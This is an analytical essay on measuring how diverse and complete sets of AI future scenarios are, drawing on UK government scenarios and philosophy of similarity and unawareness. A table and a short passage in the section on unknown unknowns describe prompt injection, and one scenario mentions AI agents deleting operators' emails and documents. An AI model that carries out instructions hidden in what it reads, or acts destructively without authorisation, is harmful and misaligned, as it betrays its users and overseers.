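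Low adoption of highly capable AI is a clearer loss. The Office lists as a limitation that its 2026 scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption. It adds that adoption might not follow capability, for instance if access is restricted or if legal and cultural barriers persist. The scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI described such a future, with a score of 5 for capability and 2 for use.

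Distance scores are poor at finding gaps of this kind. Raising capability in Augmented Growth from 3 to 5 gives a future with very capable, secure AI and good cooperation, only two steps away out of a possible 24. By this measure, the set nearly covers that future, even though AI that outperforms every expert would require very different plans from AI that matches an average person.

### The axis that was missing

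The revision is an unusual test of the scores because the Office itself decided that effects on jobs deserved a separate axis. The 2023 narratives support that decision, because a reader could not tell from the use axis which scenario had the worst unemployment. Two scenarios were coded 3 for use. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, employment falls across society, while in the 'Wild West' new digital businesses partly make up for lost jobs. The Knife's Edge scenario had the highest code for use, but many employers in it use AI to support their staff, and net job losses are limited.

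The 2023 scores did not reveal this problem, and the 2026 codes let us check whether any score could have. The new set has a mean distance of 0.48 with or without the displacement axis, and it reaches both ends of every axis in either case. Without the displacement axis, the smallest distance is slightly better and the share of cells is five times as high. An analyst with only the other five axes would have had no reason to suspect that one was missing.

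Leaving out any one of the six axes, not just displacement, gives a mean distance of 0.48 or 0.49. The scenarios differ by about the same amount on each axis, so removing one barely changes the average.

The new axis does distinguish futures that would otherwise look alike. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 on adoption. Augmented Growth scores 2 on displacement, with stable unemployment and rising wages. Take-Off scores 5 on displacement, and unemployment rises above recession levels.

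The Office had encountered a missing variable once before, in 2023, when it commissioned workshops in which 32 members of the public discussed the scenarios. The organisers replaced the access axis with one called "constraints", which included regulation and laws, because the original axes would not have let participants discuss regulation at that stage of the exercise.

### Different situations behind one code

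Each axis combines several uncertainties. Security, for instance, includes whether AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend, whether people can control them and understand their reasoning, and how much harm malicious users do. Slow Burn and Transformation Economy are both rated 4 for security, for nearly opposite reasons. In Slow Burn, AI agents still surprise their operators by deleting emails and documents, but defences generally keep up with attackers. In Transformation Economy, AI systems mostly do what their operators want, but serious misuse continues.

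The distance between the two scenarios on this axis is zero, but a government would prepare for them differently. In the first, it might require companies to supervise their agents more closely, which would do little about the hostile groups in the second.

The distribution axis combines the number of leading developers, the price of AI, and how far open models lag behind closed ones. Transformation Economy is coded 1 because two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Take-Off is coded 2, although a single partnership between the US government and the leading companies controls the best systems. The higher code may reflect that the public in Take-Off gets systems about six months behind the best, while open models in Transformation Economy lag by around 18 months. The code doesn't record whether a company or a government is in charge, which could be the most important fact about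 either future for a country that depends on access to American AI.

Societal effects have no axis. The Government Office for Science acknowledges this and suggests that policymakers develop topics such as loneliness, inequality and education themselves. It treats these effects as part of adoption, but the adoption code is a poor guide to them. In Slow Burn, which is coded 1 for adoption, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance. In Take-Off, which is coded 4, many young people prefer AI companions to human friends. A department worried about loneliness would find much the same problem in both scenarios, despite their different adoption codes.

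### What every scenario has in common

Both editions leave out action by the UK government. This makes sense for a test, since a department wants to add its own policy to each scenario and see what happens, but it means that all the scenarios have the same value on this variable. In the earlier report, the Government Office for Science calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so it does not expect any of the scenarios to be right on this point.

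Adding an axis with two values, new UK action or none, would show the effect. All five 2026 scenarios would have the value "none", so the mean distance would fall from 0.48 to 0.41, and the set would occupy 5 of 31,250 cells. Neither number would be a reason to change the scenarios, because the Office intends them to include no new UK action. But the numbers would help keep readers from mistaking the set for a survey of what could happen to the country.

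The omission is limited, since other governments do act in the scenarios. China nationalises its AI industry in Take-Off, and allied countries agree on safety standards in Augmented Growth.

Some other assumptions are easier to overlook. For the futures with more adoption and displacement, the Office assumes that investment in computing power keeps accelerating, that AI becomes much cheaper than an employee for the same job, and that the UK keeps its access to foreign models. For all five scenarios, it assumes that neither regulation nor a public backlash stops them from unfolding. It lists these assumptions and calls them highly uncertain. The assumption about access would fail if another country cut the UK off from the best models, and none of the six axes specifically covers British access.

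The ends of the axes also rest on assumptions. A capability of 1 means AI substantially more capable than the AI of mid-2026, and an adoption of 1 still means widespread use. As with the appliedAI Institute's Plateau scenario, any future below those levels would be off the scale. The Office states that its 1s and 5s are not absolute limits.

But it also presents seven key findings from its research, expert consultation and scenario analysis. The first is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Every scenario had to include this, because even the lowest capability code requires an increase. The same is true of the finding that adoption will grow. The Office also expects global competition to continue, but even the highest code for cooperation includes such competition by definition. The research behind these findings may well be sound, but their recurrence across all five scenarios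 adds no evidence for them.

Within three years, the Office moved much of the content of three of its ten 2023 wildcards into its main scenarios. In Take-Off, AI research automates itself and sets off rapid improvement, which is close to the first wildcard. People in Take-Off also argue for AI rights, and AI companions damage human relationships in two of the new narratives. The 2023 scores took no account of wildcards. The new edition no longer lists any, though it still advises departments to test their plans against shocks.

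### The same number with a new meaning

The Office redefined the ends of the axes between editions, so the codes don't mean the same in both, and 0.44 and 0.48 are not directly comparable.

| Axis | Lowest code, 2023 | Lowest code, 2026 | Highest code, 2023 | Highest code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI answers prompts under human oversight | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Early general AI sets its own goals | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
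| Use, later adoption | AI is less a part of daily life | People and businesses use AI regularly, mainly for certain tasks | AI is part of many daily practices, and the public feels positive | AI is everywhere in the economy and has considerable autonomy |
| Cooperation | Countries withhold resources and regulate differently | Rivalry over military AI leads to conflict | Countries share resources and there is less conflict | Rivalry continues, but countries agree on standards |

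The meaning of the capability codes changed a lot between the two sets. The 'Wild West' scored 3, and its AI could clone voices, make high-quality video and write convincing disinformation. Its successor, Open Frontier, scores 1, even though its AI is far more powerful, writing nearly all software and able to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. The Government Office for Science lowered the score to show that progress slows in this future, which makes sense on a scale that starts from 2026.

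The improvement on cooperation, from 3 to 5, is also smaller than it looks, because the definition was reworded. In 2023, the highest code required shared resources and less conflict. Augmented Growth scores 5 even though strategic rivalry continues and countries only partly comply with the international standards. It might have scored 4 on the old scale. The set still contains a more cooperative future than it did before.

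The highest code for use in 2023 included positive public feeling about AI, but the highest code for adoption in 2026 doesn't require it. Transformation Economy scores 5 for adoption even though it describes large protests against AI. Under the 2023 definition, an analyst would have had to choose whether to score it on the level of use or on public feeling.

An official could avoid these problems by recoding all ten scenarios on one fixed scale. The AI in the 'Wild West' and AI Disappoints scenarios would probably fall below the bottom of the 2026 capability axis, since that axis starts above what AI could do in mid-2026. The Office had good reason to drop such futures. Updating a set to keep up with events moves the ends of its axes, so its scores measure spread within the range that looked plausible at the time.

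### One department's version

The Office encourages departments to adapt the scenarios, and its report includes an example from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed that highly capable AI will exist, instead of treating capability as a variable, and asked how the UK would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It kept access, security, adoption and cooperation, redefined them for health and care, and chose three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

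On the original codes for those four axes, the three scenarios have a mean distance of 0.46, close to the full set's 0.48. But their adoption codes are 4, 5 and 4, so they cover only one of four possible steps on depth of adoption, which was one of the uncertainties the department kept. None of the three describes a future in which hospitals have excellent AI but hardly use it.

The department may have restored some of that variety in its own versions. It extended each scenario further into the future and widened what adoption covers to include whether the health service builds its own capability or comes to depend on a supplier's platform. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry, partly to check whether the scenarios were complete, and used their answers to refine them.

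## Whether any choice of variables is neutral

The Department of Health and Social Care started from the government's AI scenarios and ended with different variables, because it had a different question to answer. Scores would be easier to trust if there were a neutral choice of variables that every analyst had to accept. A short argument suggests that there isn't one:

1. A score for spread needs a measure of how different two futures are.
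2. A measure of difference needs a list of features and a weight for each.
3. Logic alone supplies neither the list nor the weights.
4. So somebody has to choose them, and the score depends on the choice.

The first premise is obvious for scores based on distance, but it also holds for the share of occupied cells. An analyst who assigns futures to cells decides which ones count as different, and treats the difference between any two in the same cell as zero. Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the choice in the second premise, because adding up unweighted differences gives every variable a weight of one.

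The argument's weak point is the step from the third premise to the conclusion, because something other than logic, such as science or the decision at hand, might settle the choice of variables.

### Counting every feature

Counting all features to avoid choosing among them makes every pair of different things equally similar, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

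In future X, progress in AI is slow and two companies lead. Future Y is the same except that three companies lead. In future Z, humans have lost control of AI. Any yes-or-no feature picks out a class of futures, those that have the feature. With three futures, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible classes, including the empty one. Two futures agree on a class if both are in it or both are outside it.

| Futures in the class | X and Y agree | X and Z agree | Y and Z agree |
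|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| X | no | no | yes |
| Y | no | yes | no |
| Z | yes | no | no |
| X, Y | yes | no | no |
| X, Z | no | yes | no |
| Y, Z | no | no | yes |
| X, Y, Z | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total agreements** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

X and Y are nearly identical, yet they agree no more often than X and Z do. The same holds for any number of futures. With $n$ futures there are $2^n$ classes. For any two futures, a quarter of the classes contain both, a quarter contain neither, a quarter contain only the first, and a quarter contain only the second, so the two agree on exactly half of the classes. If an analyst measured distance as the share of classes on which two futures disagree, every pair would be ½ apart. Every set of different scenarios would then have the same mean distance and the same smallest distance, and the diversity scores would be useless.

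The philosopher Nelson Goodman made nearly the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). He counted only the classes that contain both things, so with three things in the universe, any two share exactly two classes. He concluded that we cannot measure similarity by counting shared properties.

Rejecting any of these classes as silly requires a judgment about which features matter, and the logic of classes contains no such judgment. This holds even for the class of X and Z, which corresponds to a feature like "either two companies lead or humans have lost control". In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) grouped his theorem with Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before some chosen date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but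 the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

The theorem rules out counting all features equally as a neutral rule, but it leaves open whether some other rule could be neutral. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes giving each class a weight that depends on the length of a computer program that generates it, so that simpler classes count for more. This breaks the tie, but the preference for simplicity is an extra assumption, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. Simplicity is also a poor guide to importance for a planner, since a complicated feature of the future can do the most damage.

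### The same information in different variables

Even if an analyst had a complete list of variables, distances could still depend on how the list describes the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher David Miller's argument about what it means for a false theory to be close to the truth.

The weather is hot, rainy and windy. One person guesses that it is cold, rainy and windy, and makes one mistake. Another guesses that it is cold, dry and still, and makes three. We can also call weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, minnesotan and arizonan. In these terms, the first guess gets all three wrong, while the second gets only the temperature wrong. The new terms keep all the information in the old ones, because anyone who knows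 the temperature and whether the weather is minnesotan can work out whether it is raining.

Miller's words are artificial, but the same reversal happens with ordinary policy variables. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each have strict or lax AI rules. One analyst records the rules in A and the rules in B. A second records the rules in A and whether B's rules are the same. Each can work out exactly what the other recorded.

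| Scenario set | Distance, first analyst | Distance, second analyst | Values included, first analyst | Values included, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict; both lax | 2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Both strict; only B strict | 1 | 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The first analyst would prefer the first set by both scores, and the second analyst the second set. The share of occupied cells is 2/4 in every case, because this recoding only relabels the cells. That share changes when an analyst merges or splits cells.

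### Choosing a scale

Even a single variable can have several reasonable scales. The standard examples come from probability, where people have long tried to treat possibilities equally when they have no reason to favour any.

In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a chord drawn at random in a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line between two points on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one end is fixed and the other is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. It is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value up to the radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. Shackel explains in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that treating chords equally requires a way to measure sets of chords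 before assigning probabilities, and that chords have no natural measure.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives a simpler case in *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of up to 1 cm is 1/2. But the cubes also have faces of up to 4 cm² and volumes of up to 8 cm³, and a 1 cm cube has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³. The probability is therefore 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely.

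A coverage score doesn't have to involve probabilities, but it raises the same problem, because an analyst has to decide which parts of a range count as equally large. For example, five scenarios might assume that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 months. If the doubling time is $t$ months, there are $12/t$ doublings in a year, so task length grows by a factor of $2^{12/t}$ each year.

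| Doubling time (months) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings per year | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Yearly growth factor | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 64 |

The doubling times are evenly spaced, but four of the five growth factors lie in the lowest tenth of their range, below about 8.5. The next table shows how the five scenarios score on each scale, with distances given as a share of the range.

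| Score | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Smallest distance | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Worst-covered point to nearest scenario | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

An analyst who used growth factors would see a large gap between 8 and 64 and want to fill it. Five evenly spaced growth factors over the first analyst's full range correspond to doubling times of about 10, 2.9, 2.4, 2.1 and 2 months, so no scenario has a doubling time between 3 and 10 months, which is most of that range.

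Both scales are useful. A regulator that has to update its safety tests at every doubling needs to know how many months it has between updates. A company deciding whether to sign a one-year contract for today's AI cares more about how much better next year's AI will be.

The best-known way to preserve equal treatment is to use a logarithmic scale, on which equal multiples count as equal distances, so going from 1 to 2 is as large a step as going from 2 to 4. Van Fraassen shows that this works for the cubes, provided the range excludes zero. If edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the probability of an edge of up to 2 cm is 0.63, and so is the probability of a face area of up to 4 cm².

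But he also shows, following the philosopher Peter Milne, that it fails for a mixture of wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that water makes up at least half of the liquid is 0.27 on a logarithmic scale of water's share of the total, and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale of the ratio of wine to water.

The AI example fails in the same way. If we take logarithms, the four-month scenario is 57% of the way from the slowest scenario to the fastest, whether we use doubling times or doublings per year. If we use the logarithm of the growth factor instead, it is 38% of the way.

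These scales keep the scenarios in the same order, but the order can also be a matter of choice. Goodman's example is musical pitch. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D above it than to high C, but a musician might reasonably find the two Cs more alike.

### Weights and double counting

If two variables record the same factor under different names, that factor counts twice. In the line set, many companies have access throughout and progress is slow, steady or fast. In a second set, progress is steady throughout and access extends to a few companies, many companies or anyone. Each set has a mean distance of 0.33 as a share of the maximum. Suppose a third variable, growth in computing power, has the same value as the pace of progress in every future. Although no scenario has changed, adding this variable raises the line set's score to 0.44 and lowers the second set's to 0.22.

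In the Government Office for Science's 2026 set, which scenarios are closest to each other depends on how the axes are divided. On the set's six axes, Open Frontier is 12 steps from each of Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. If the Office had split security into two axes, one for misuse and one for control of AI systems, and given each scenario its security code on both, Take-Off would be the nearest of the three, at 13 steps, and Augmented Growth the furthest, at 15. If it had split distribution in the same way instead, Augmented Growth would be the nearest, at 14, and Transformation Economy the furthest, at 16.

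A variable that partly duplicates another is harder to spot than an exact duplicate. The Office split a single axis into adoption and labour displacement, and the codes for the two have a correlation of 0.73 across the five scenarios. The split therefore gives extra weight to what they have in common. An analyst can't determine from the codes whether this drawback outweighs the benefit of separating them.

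The philosopher Michael Morreau doubts that there are any correct weights. In *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010), he borrows an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes about leather-bound books. A book in red morocco resembles one in blue morocco in its leather and one in red calf in its colour. Nobody can say how much similarity in colour would make up for a given difference in leather.

Morreau supports this with a version of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems. If overall similarity depends only on similarities in several separate respects, then under conditions he defends, one respect must override the others, so that anything closer in that respect is at least as close overall, however different it is otherwise.

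The distance formula for scenarios avoids this result by fixing an exchange rate between axes. In the government's sets, moving from one end of any axis to the other counts as four steps, so going from near-monopoly to open access counts the same as going from military rivalry to international cooperation. Morreau accepts that people may sometimes set such rates for themselves. Car enthusiasts, for example, could decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean crashed. Analysts can do the same, but they should then present the weights as their own decision.

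### Are some features more natural?

A realist can reply that the world has a structure of its own and that good variables match it. On this view, heat and rain are real features of the weather, while "minnesotan" is an arbitrary combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher David Armstrong, who held that mature science will identify the genuine properties.

The reply works well against the strangest features. The pace of AI progress has effects on jobs, security and investment that economists and engineers can study. The feature "either two companies lead or humans have lost control" doesn't have one set of effects, so an analyst has good reason to leave it out.

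Appealing to natural features works less well in the cases that cause trouble in practice. Doubling times are as natural as growth factors, and a country's rules are as natural a feature as whether two countries' rules match. Being natural also doesn't determine how much weight a feature should get. The encyclopedia adds that people may not know which features are genuine, and suggests that evidence, for instance about causes, could help. But there is little such evidence about kinds of AI that nobody has built.

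### When different encodings agree

The analyst may not need a single correct encoding if all the sensible ones give the same result, and sometimes they nearly do. The mean distance of the five doubling-time scenarios fell only from 0.50 to 0.42 across the three scales, and leaving out any one axis of the government's 2026 set barely changed its score. The smallest distance varied far more and was 29 times as large on one scale as on another.

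Some findings don't depend on the scale. No scenario in the 2023 set went above the middle code for cooperation, and stretching or squeezing that axis wouldn't change that. Other findings don't depend on the weights. Slow Burn is at least as far from Take-Off as Transformation Economy is on all six axes, so no set of weights could make Slow Burn the closer one. Morreau accepts such comparisons but thinks they are too rare to support much.

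Comparisons that hold for all weights are rare in the government's set too. The four other scenarios form six pairs, and in only one pair is the same scenario closer to Take-Off whatever the weights. In that pair, Transformation Economy is closer than Slow Burn. Even this result depends on the scale. On the distribution axis, Take-Off is coded 2, Slow Burn 3 and Transformation Economy 1. If the step from 1 to 2 were larger than the step from 2 to 3, Transformation Economy would be further from Take-Off on that axis, and giving the axis enough weight could reverse the order.

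An analyst should therefore try several encodings and report the results that hold in all of them. But the encodings may give the same results because the same people wrote them and left out the same things. The solar forecasts were all wrong in the same direction for a similar reason. Matching results are better evidence when the encodings come from people who disagree about what matters.

### Letting the decision choose

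The most practical reply is that nobody needs a neutral encoding, because a scenario set exists to help with a decision, and the decision determines which variables are relevant. Goodman himself thought similarity was clear enough in a specific context. He notes that at an airport check-in desk, a pilot compares bags by weight and a passenger compares them by owner and destination, and both can easily say which bags are alike.

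This idea can even produce a measure of difference without a list of features. Let $A$ be the plans under consideration and $u(a, f)$ the value of plan $a$ in future $f$. The distance between two futures is then the largest difference they make to the value of any plan:

$$d_A(f, g) = \max_{a \in A} |u(a, f) - u(a, g)|.$$

In the example of the two countries with strict or lax rules, suppose a company wants to sell an AI product in both and can build one version or two. One version would earn £10 million if the countries have the same rules and £4 million if they don't. Two versions would earn £7 million either way. For this company, the distance between "both strict" and "both lax" is zero, while the distance between "both strict" and "only B strict" is £6 million. A charity that works to prevent accidents in both countries would see "both strict" and "both lax" as opposites. The company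 should record whether the rules match, and the charity should record the rules in each country.

Relevance therefore settles many choices that logic alone does not settle, including some choices of scale and weight. The resulting score still isn't neutral, but readers can inspect the purpose it depends on. A set with many users is harder to give a single score. The government, for example, wrote its scenarios for every department, and a set that is well spread for the Treasury could be narrow for the health service.

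The formula needs a value for every plan in every future, so whoever uses it has to know which outcomes could occur and what would affect the plans. Suppose country B might pass a law that only domestic companies can sell AI. If the company hasn't thought of this, it will enter £10 million for one version in "both strict" and treat all futures with strict rules as the same, even though in some of them it would lose the whole market in B. The calculated distance between strict futures with and without the law will then be zero, although the law is highly relevant to the company's decision.

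The same difficulty arises in Goodman's example of three glasses. The first two hold colourless liquid and the third holds red, so the first two look most alike. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. A thirsty person should group the first glass with the third, though only someone who suspects that a glass might hold acid would think to look beyond colour.

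## Unknown unknowns and the "everything else" category

The company selling an AI product hadn't considered that country B might pass a law against foreign sellers. If it had listed whether B would pass such a law as a question and guessed wrong, its set could still have included a scenario with the right answer. Because it never listed the question, a scenario would have mentioned the law only by luck. The situation is worse when nobody yet has the ideas needed to state a possibility.

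### Three kinds of ignorance

*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book on reasoning about possibilities one hasn't thought of, describes a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. She knows that the moth might not eat the cactus. She hasn't thought that it might eat native plants and become a pest itself, although she has the words to describe this. Early industrialists lacked even the words to describe the greenhouse effect, which was beyond the science of their day.

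| Kind of ignorance | Example without AI | Example with AI | What a coverage score registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed question with an unknown answer | Will the moth eat the cactus? | How capable will AI be in 2030? | Whether the set includes each listed answer |
| A possibility that nobody thought of but could have stated | The moth becomes a pest | Country B bans foreign sellers of AI | Nothing, until somebody adds it |
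| A possibility for which the analyst lacks the concepts | The greenhouse effect, for early industrialists | Prompt injection, for an analyst in 1980 | Nothing, and the analyst has no way to add it |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant that reads them carries them out. An analyst in 1980 who knew only expert systems, which followed rules that programmers had written, would have had no concept of a program that picks up new instructions from the text it reads. An example of an unknown unknown has to come from the past, because anyone who could give a current one would already have the concept.

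The boundary between the last two rows is blurry, since people in 1980 could have understood prompt injection if someone had explained it to them. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as unaware of a possibility whenever the person couldn't factor it into the decision without more evidence or reflection, whether the cause is a missing concept or absent-mindedness. A coverage score can't detect the gap in either case. But the remedy depends on the cause, because asking more people can fix an oversight but can't supply a concept that nobody has.

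### Small worlds

Nobody can plan for every detail of the future, so people work on simplified problems. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage called such a problem a "small world". Each state of a small world stands for many states of a larger, more detailed one. For the conservationist, "the moth eats the cactus" covers futures in which the moth then starves and futures in which it moves on to native plants.

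A scenario grid is a small world in this sense, and the encoding that assigns each future to a cell maps the large world to the small one. Savage built a smaller world by ignoring distinctions between states, and did not allow it to leave out any state. His small worlds can therefore be too coarse, but they have a place for every future, whereas an analyst's grid might have no cell for some futures.

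Later work on growing awareness deals with both kinds of gap. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a cinema that will show a film in French or German, either a thriller or a comedy. If you realise that the language could be easy or difficult, each of the four possibilities splits in two, which they call refinement. If you realise that the film could also be a drama, your list of genres was incomplete, and they call adding the new genre expansion. In their model, refinement makes the description of each possibility longer, while expansion adds descriptions of the same length.

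Refinement and expansion affect the scores differently. The grid of AI pace and access, for example, has a scenario in each of its nine cells. An analyst could refine it by asking whether a government has seized the leading companies, or expand it by adding a fourth pace below "slow", in which people end up with less AI than they have today.

| Grid | Cells | Share occupied | Range on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
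| Original | 9 | 9/9 | 1 |
| Refined by government seizure | 18 | 9/18 | 1 |
| Expanded by a backward pace | 12 | 9/12 | 0.67 |

After a refinement, everything the analyst reported about the old variables is still true, but an expansion shows that the analyst was wrong to claim the set spanned the whole range of pace. The analyst could not have foreseen either change from the scores, because every score was at its best value beforehand.

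The same discovery can count as a refinement or an expansion, depending on what the person had assumed. The pest possibility refines the conservationist's "moth eats the cactus" if she had left open what else the moth would eat, but it is an expansion if she had assumed the moth would eat nothing else. Defining the cells in writing therefore helps, because it settles in advance whether a surprising future belongs in an existing cell.

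Steele and Stefánsson interpret scenario planning as an attempt to make expansion unnecessary. In their view, planners try to reach the point where any later discovery only refines what they have listed and leaves the ranking of their options roughly unchanged. A set could meet this standard without being complete, but a coverage score can't show that it does, because that depends on how the unlisted details would affect the options.

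### What happens to the old probabilities

Some scenario sets come with probabilities, and then a new possibility has to take its share from the old ones. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a theory of how beliefs should change when this happens. Its central rule is that the old possibilities keep their probabilities relative to each other. If $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, $P$ is the probability before the discovery and $P^+$ the probability after it, then

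$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}.$$

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Here the person adds a possibility and scales the others down in proportion, hence the name. The philosopher Richard Bradley endorses much the same rule in his 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*.

In the appliedAI Institute's projections, Plateau has a probability of 5%, Continued Pace 50% and Accelerated Pace 45%. If a reader adds a fourth projection, in which AI becomes scarcer than it is today, and gives it 10%, the rule reduces the others to 4.5%, 45% and 40.5%. Accelerated Pace remains nine times as likely as Plateau.

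That would be reasonable if the new projection had no bearing on the old ones. But suppose the reader added it after realising that a war could cut off the supply of chips. A shorter war would cut off only some of the chips, and progress would slow to a plateau. The reader now has a reason to consider Plateau more likely relative to Accelerated Pace, so the ratio should fall below nine.

Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample with the same structure. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then another friend suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to the two of them just being warm friends.

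Refinement can break the rule too. In the cinema example, you remember that the owner is simple-minded and would prefer a film in easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

A defender of the rule could say that you first add the party and keep the old ratio, then learn something from it and revise. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps to learn from. They accept the rule when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. A rescaling formula can't determine whether it is irrelevant, so that takes judgment about the subject. The dispute makes little practical difference to an analyst adding a scenario, since the old ratios may have to change either way.

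### Adding "something else"

The obvious way to complete a list is to add "other" at the end. Philosophers of science call this a catch-all and usually credit the idea to Abner Shimony. Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* illustrates it with nineteenth-century theories of light. One theory held that light consists of particles and another that it consists of waves, but scientists couldn't be sure that either was true. Adding a third hypothesis, that both are false, makes the list exhaustive by logic alone.

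Savage defended the same device in a discussion with other statisticians, published in 1962 and reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). George Barnard had objected that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Savage agreed but said one can always add "something else". Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Nobody can answer that, because only a definite hypothesis gives a probability to the data.

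Salmon makes the same complaint about theories of light. He calls the catch-all a hypothesis only in a "Pickwickian sense", meaning in name only, because it lumps together every theory that nobody takes seriously and every theory that nobody has invented yet. One would have to guess the future history of science to work out how well it predicts an observation. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports that Shimony himself suggested giving the catch-all no numerical probability.

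Adding an "other" category changes a coverage score without providing any information about what is missing. The nine scenarios discussed earlier fill the grid of pace and access. If the analyst adds a single cell called "other", the set covers 9 of 10 cells, or 90%. If the analyst instead adds an "other" value to each variable, there are $4 \times 4 = 16$ cells and the same set covers 56%.

With the single cell, dividing the known possibilities more finely also makes the unknown ones look negligible, although the analyst has learned nothing about them. With $N$ listed cells, the best score that listed scenarios can reach is $N/(N+1)$, which is 90% for the small grid and 99.9% for the Finnish electricity company's 1,728 cells. Putting an "other" value on every variable instead makes the unknown possibilities look much larger, and the electricity company's best score would be 1,728 out of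 8,000, or 22%.

An "other" category also doesn't help with omitted variables. A future in which a government has seized the leading companies still fits one of the existing cells, so nobody would file it under "other". An analyst could put a small catch-all inside each cell for versions of that future with some important unlisted feature. Steele and Stefánsson describe a similar device, but these catch-alls would add another arbitrary number to the count.

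### Why "other" has no location

Distance scores have a more basic problem, because they need a position for every value and "other" has none. For the pace of progress, "other" might include anything slower than "slow", anything faster than "fast", and futures in which the pace no longer means anything.

In Savage's example, asking for the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal, leaves out some possibilities even though the answer could be any temperature. The metal might turn straight into vapour without melting, or soften gradually like glass. "It has no melting point" is not a temperature, so it is no closer to 900 degrees than to 1,000.

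An analyst could simply assign a distance. In the corner set, the three scenarios have a mean distance of 1.33. Add "other" as a fourth, and suppose it is $\delta$ units from each of them. The mean distance becomes

$$\bar d = \frac{1 + 1 + 2 + 3\delta}{6}.$$

The mean falls to 1.17 if $\delta$ is 1 and rises to 2.17 if $\delta$ is 3. The analyst made up $\delta$, so the change in the score gives no information about the future.

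A scenario can't represent "other" either. Once someone describes an unlisted future, it joins the list, and the catch-all shrinks to whatever is left. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's theory, each new hypothesis splits the old catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all. A department that wanted to test a policy against "other" would face Barnard's question about the penny, because nobody can say how a policy would perform in a future that nobody has described.

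A catch-all can still be useful in making a decision. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish between all the possibilities a person has missed and those the person suspects may be missing. They doubt that anyone can make sense of the first, since knowing what remains would require grasping the complete set of possibilities. They find the second workable. Their example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might think the plan better than doing nothing in every outcome on the list, and still reject it because they suspect the list is incomplete.

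Suppose the plan is 10 units better in all the listed outcomes, which have a combined probability of 90%, but the policymaker fears it would be 100 units worse in the remaining 10%. The expected difference is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$, so the plan looks worse overall because of outcomes the policymaker can't describe. How well people can estimate such a remainder is an empirical question, but even a good estimate would consist of a probability and a value, with no position in the variable space.

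### Leaving "other" out of the comparison

Salmon's remedy is to stop asking how probable a theory is and ask only which of two theories is better supported. Given evidence $E$, and leaving background knowledge implicit, the comparison is

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid E)}{P(T_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)\,P(E \mid T_1)}{P(T_2)\,P(E \mid T_2)}.$$

The catch-all doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so nobody needs to evaluate it. An analyst might hope to avoid it with scenarios too, by reporting only that one set covers more than another and dropping the claim that either covers the future.

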